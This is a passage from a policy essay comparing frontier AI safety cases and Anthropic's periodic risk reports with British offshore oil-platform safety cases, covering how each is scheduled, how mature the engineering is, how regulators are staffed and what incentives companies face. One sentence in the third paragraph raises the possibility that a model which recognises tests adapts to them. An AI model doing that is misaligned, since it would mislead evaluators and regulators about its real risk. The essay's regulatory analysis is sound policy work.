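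Anthropic has chosen an approach between the two. It called Bowman's document a risk report because "safety case" implied too much rigour, although the whole document is an argument that the risk is very low. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months. As *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out, this schedule isn't tied to model releases, and releases don't have to wait for a report. A regular schedule covers models that a company uses only internally, which may be dangerous even before release. But it also lets a company release a model months before explaining its risks.

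### How far AI resembles an oil platform

When Britain introduced offshore safety cases, engineers already knew that the main dangers included fire, explosion, collision and the sea. They could still miss how faults might combine, but they weren't discovering new kinds of hazard each year. AI developers also have a list of dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they know far less about how a particular model might cause each one, and a new model may have abilities that nobody expected.

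AI risks also differ from fire because people trying to misuse a model adapt to the safety case, and a model that recognises tests might too. An AI safety case therefore needs evidence from people who have tried hard to defeat the safeguards, not just evidence of good performance under ordinary conditions.

The engineering behind offshore safety cases was also more mature. Companies could calculate how gas would spread and consult records of valve failures, and they had established standards for much of their equipment. Feakins and colleagues note that carmakers have a detailed international standard for the safety of electronic systems, but that frontier AI has no equivalent. This is a reason for caution about both approaches, since a regulator that can't judge a developer's argument will also find it hard to write a good test.

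The difference between offshore and AI regulators is partly a result of government choices. HSE had 108 offshore inspectors for 216 safety cases. The European code's drafters asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit to oversee perhaps 5 to 15 developers, which would be generous by comparison if the staff had the right skills. HSE's inspectors also had to learn the new system as they went. A government that waited for a mature regulator before requiring safety cases might never get one, because regulators develop much of their skill by reviewing safety cases.

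The offshore system also gave companies two strong incentives that AI developers lack. An explosion would destroy the operator's own platform and kill its workers, whereas an AI catastrophe might mostly harm strangers. The operator also couldn't run the platform until HSE had accepted its safety case. The European code and the Californian law both require developers to explain their safety practices, but neither requires them to wait for a regulator to accept them.
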